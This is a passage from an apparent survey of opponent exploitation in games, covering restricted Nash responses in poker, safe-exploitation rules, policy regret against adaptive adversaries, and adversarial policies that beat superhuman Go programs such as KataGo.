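The best response to A60 won nearly three times as much as A60 would have lost by folding every hand, but it lost heavily to all the other programs. The restricted response still won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium program did, and roughly broke even against the rest. Against S1399, which had smaller weaknesses, the restricted response gave up almost nothing.

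All seven restricted responses did worse than the near-equilibrium program against opponents they were not built for, some by only a few points and the responses to A60 and A80 by more than 40. Using the wrong model therefore still hurts a player's results, though far less than with a best response.

In practice a player would have several models and need to find out which one fits the opponent. Johanson and colleagues gave a learning algorithm four restricted responses to choose from during matches of 1,000 hands. It won more than the near-equilibrium program, even against two competition programs that nobody had modelled. The same algorithm did badly against those two when given four best responses instead. Two programs are a small sample, but this is the right kind of test, because a player will rarely have a model of the exact opponent they meet or be able to observe that opponent for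 five million hands.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response may lose up to its exploitability on every hand. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) looked for ways to exploit an opponent while still expecting at least the value of the game over the whole match. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible.

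Their method depends on gifts, which are mistakes that lower the opponent's expected score even against an equilibrium strategy. Rock-paper-scissors has none, because every move averages 0 against uniform play. Suppose we add a fourth move, "pass", which loses 1 point to each of the other three and ties with itself. An opponent who passes against a uniform player gives away 1 point. The player can then risk that point by playing paper once and still expect to score at least 0 overall.

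The player keeps a running total $k_t$ of gifts, starting from zero. After each round they add what their strategy $\sigma_t$ was worth on average against the opponent's action $a_t$, minus the value of the game:

$$k_{t+1} = k_t + u(\sigma_t, a_t) - v$$

If the player only ever uses strategies with an exploitability of at most $k_t$, then $u(\sigma_t,a_t)$ is at least $v - k_t$ and the total never falls below zero. This guarantee requires $u(\sigma_t,a_t)$ to be averaged over the player's own random choices. Someone who plays uniformly and happens to win five rounds in a row has received no gift, and would lose the guarantee if they risked those five points.

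McCracken and Bowling had proposed a looser rule in 2004. It adds a small allowance each round, such as $1/t$ points in round $t$, so the player can begin exploiting before any gift arrives. The allowances average 0.29 points a round over ten rounds and less than 0.01 over 1,000. The guarantee therefore holds only in the long run and offers little protection in a short match.

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) uses a fixed limit instead. Every strategy the player uses, including those used only to learn about the opponent, must have a worst-case value within $\rho$ of that of a trusted starting strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a limit of 0.1 would let the player earn up to 0.05 a round from the rock-lover. Over 1,000 rounds, the player could win about 50 points from the rock-lover or, in the worst case, lose about 100.

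Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms need an exact equilibrium, which nobody has for the largest forms of poker. Jeary and Turrini replace the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of whatever strategy the player already has. This makes the method usable but weakens the guarantee. Suppose a strategy could lose 100 points a hand to a perfect opponent but breaks even against the real one. Under the new rule, each of those hands counts as a gift of 100 points, so the player may risk points that the opponent never gave away. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge and colleagues, 2024) also starts from the fact that computed strategies are already exploitable, but proposes a different standard, adaptation safety. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) instead describes a player that measures the risk directly by computing the exact exploitability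 of each new strategy before using it, which is possible only in games small enough to solve.

A player who accepts a small loss over the whole match can exploit opponents much more. *Best of Both Worlds* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for games like rock-paper-scissors that can exploit a weak opponent even without gifts. It starts with nearly all its weight on the equilibrium strategy and the rest on a strategy it learns during play. It doubles the learned strategy's weight only when the equilibrium strategy has fallen far enough behind.

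The doubling limits the loss. A unit here is the largest difference a single round can make, which is 2 points. The algorithm risks 1 unit at first, and risks 2 only after an estimated gain of 1. It must then gain 2 more before risking 4, and so on. If it loses 8 units after gaining 1, 2 and 4, it is down by 1 unit overall. The expected loss over the whole match therefore cannot exceed 2 points, however long the match lasts.

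The winnings take much longer to guarantee. Against the rock-lover, the bounds in the proof together ensure a profit only after roughly 900,000 rounds, though the real profit may well come far sooner. The proof also requires the equilibrium strategy to use every move. If it doesn't, the algorithm can still run on the moves the equilibrium uses, but it may miss an opportunity that calls for one of the others. The winnings also depend on the opponent not reacting to the player's choices.

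### Regret when the opponent reacts

Müller and colleagues state their results in terms of regret, the usual measure of success in online prediction, where a predictor chooses repeatedly and learns from each outcome. Regret is the predictor's total loss minus the total loss from the single action that would have done best if chosen in every round. If a predictor loses 400 over 1,000 rounds and that action would have lost 350, the regret is 50. Good algorithms keep regret growing no faster than about the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

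This makes sense if the adversary's choices would have been the same whatever the predictor did. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) show what goes wrong otherwise. Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the loss in round $t$, which can depend on every action so far. Ordinary regret compares the predictor's actions $X_1,\dots,X_T$ with a fixed action $y$ as follows:

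$$\max_y\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\right]$$

The second term describes an impossible situation, in which the predictor plays $y$ but the adversary reacts to the actions the predictor actually took. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation of ordinary regret against an adaptive adversary.

Minimising ordinary regret can lead a designer to abandon the best strategy available. When the spam filter uses its best published mix of relying on feature A and relying on feature B, the adversary disguises A every time and the filter loses 0.67 per message. Always relying on B would have lost nothing against those same messages, so the designer's ordinary regret is 0.67 per message, and an algorithm that minimises this regret will move towards B. But if the filter always relied on B, the adversary would disguise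 B and the filter would lose 3 per message.

Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the predictor's loss with what a fixed action would have lost if the adversary had reacted to that action all along:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right] - \min_y\ \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)$$

For the published filter this is 0.67 minus 3, or −2.33 per message, so the designer has nothing to regret.

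No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every adaptive adversary. To prove this, consider an adversary that remembers the predictor's first action, which is $y$ with probability $p$. The adversary imposes no loss in the first round. After that, the loss is 1 in every round if the first action was $y$, and 0 otherwise. The predictor expects to lose $p(T-1)$, while any other fixed action would have lost nothing. With three possible actions, at least one has a probability of 1/3 or more, so over 1,000 rounds the adversary can cause a policy regret of at least 333. Ordinary regret is zero throughout, because nothing the predictor does after the first round changes its loss.

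Learning becomes possible again if the adversary remembers only the last $m$ rounds. The predictor chooses an action, repeats it for a block of $\tau$ rounds, and treats the average loss over the block as a single result. Earlier actions affect only the first $m$ rounds of each block, so the predictor can learn from the rest how the adversary responds to the repeated action. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the best blocks are about 100 rounds long, and the bound on regret rises from about 1,000 to about 10,000, which is still only 0.01 per round. But the blocks have to be longer than the adversary's memory, so they would have to be long against a fraudster who remembers a lender's rule from last year.

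### Strong on average, weak at worst

Players usually measure strength by results against a range of opponents, but these results can be a poor guide to exploitability. In the poker tests, PsOpti4 and A80 looked about equally good against the near-equilibrium program, losing 36 and 41 respectively. Against a best response, PsOpti4 lost 137 and A80 lost 1,048. Davis (2015) notes extensive evidence that exploitability correlates poorly with results in individual matches, and also criticises it for ignoring how likely the worst case is. A program's designer needs to know both its match results and its exploitability, since a weakness matters only if an opponent can find it.

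Measuring a poker strategy's exploitability requires calculating a best response to it, which normally means working through the whole game tree. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) aimed to speed up this calculation. By 2015, researchers had a strategy for two-player limit hold'em with a measured exploitability below 1 thousandth of a big blind per hand, the same unit as in the earlier tests. According to course slides from Swarthmore College, this strategy would still have a 5% chance of finishing ahead after a lifetime of hands against an opponent who best-responds.

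Poker programs achieve this largely through a kind of self-play called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program repeatedly plays both sides and records its regret for each decision. In a two-player zero-sum game, if both sides' average regret falls towards zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium, a guarantee that not all forms of self-play have. Two learners in rock-paper-scissors may keep cycling through the three moves for ever, but their average play can still approach choosing each move equally often. Ordinary regret is useful here because the designer controls both sides and uses the averages.

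### Superhuman programs that lose at Go

Go programs became much stronger than any human by playing against themselves. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It plays Go badly and loses to amateurs, but leads KataGo into serious blunders. It also beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use its method.

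Nobody can compute a best response for the whole of Go, but an adversary's results give a lower bound on a program's exploitability. If the players take each colour equally often, perfect play guarantees an average score of at least 50%. A program that loses 97% of its games to one opponent therefore falls short of that guarantee by at least 47 of a possible 50 percentage points. This weakness had not shown up in its games against humans and other programs.

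Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developer had already added positions based on the known attacks to its training. Tseng and colleagues trained another version through nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new program that uses a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each. The table shows the adversaries' win rates and how much the defended program searched before each move. KataGo needs to search only about 64 positions to play at a superhuman level.

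| Defended program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, December 2023** | 512 | 91% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 512 | 81% |
| **Nine rounds of attack and defence** | 65,536 | 42% |
| **Vision transformer** | 65,536 | 78% |

These defences did work against the attacks they were built for. The version of KataGo trained on the known positions never lost to the original adversary, and the program from the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games to earlier adversaries. The latter also became harder to attack when it searched more. The adversary that won 81% of games at the lower setting won only 4% when the program searched 4,096 positions. But a different adversary won 42% when the program searched 16 times as many, so the first adversary's 4% was due to its own limits and understated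 the program's weaknesses.

Attacking also took less computing than building the target. The adversary that won 91% of its games needed 6% of the computing used to train KataGo, and the one that won 81% needed less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. Within the nine rounds, though, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Most of the new attacks were variations on the original one. Humans who have seen one can easily handle the rest, but the programs had to learn each variation almost from scratch.

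Because the vision transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions it misjudges, and the same can happen when a language model trains against its own attacker. The researchers suggest trying methods that train against a varied population of opponents or aim directly for an equilibrium. One equilibrium method has already worked well in Stratego, a board game with a far larger game tree than Go's. However, playing well does not by itself show that a program is hard to exploit.

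Concealment might also help. The adversaries could not see the programs' weights, but they could use the networks to evaluate any position, both in training and during games. The adversary that won 81% of its games won only 13% when it played without searching, and therefore without using the other program's network. The drop overstates what secrecy would achieve, because the adversary also lost the benefit of looking ahead. However, the adversary had learned its strategy with access to the network, and the original adversary beat several programs that it had never trained against.

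All of these adversaries trained against a frozen copy of their target. A program that kept learning from its defeats would be harder to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues suggest this defence but did not test it. The program would have to learn quickly. After training that would take 500 days on one graphics processor, or about a day on 500, one adversary was winning over 60% of its games against a target that searched 256 positions per move.
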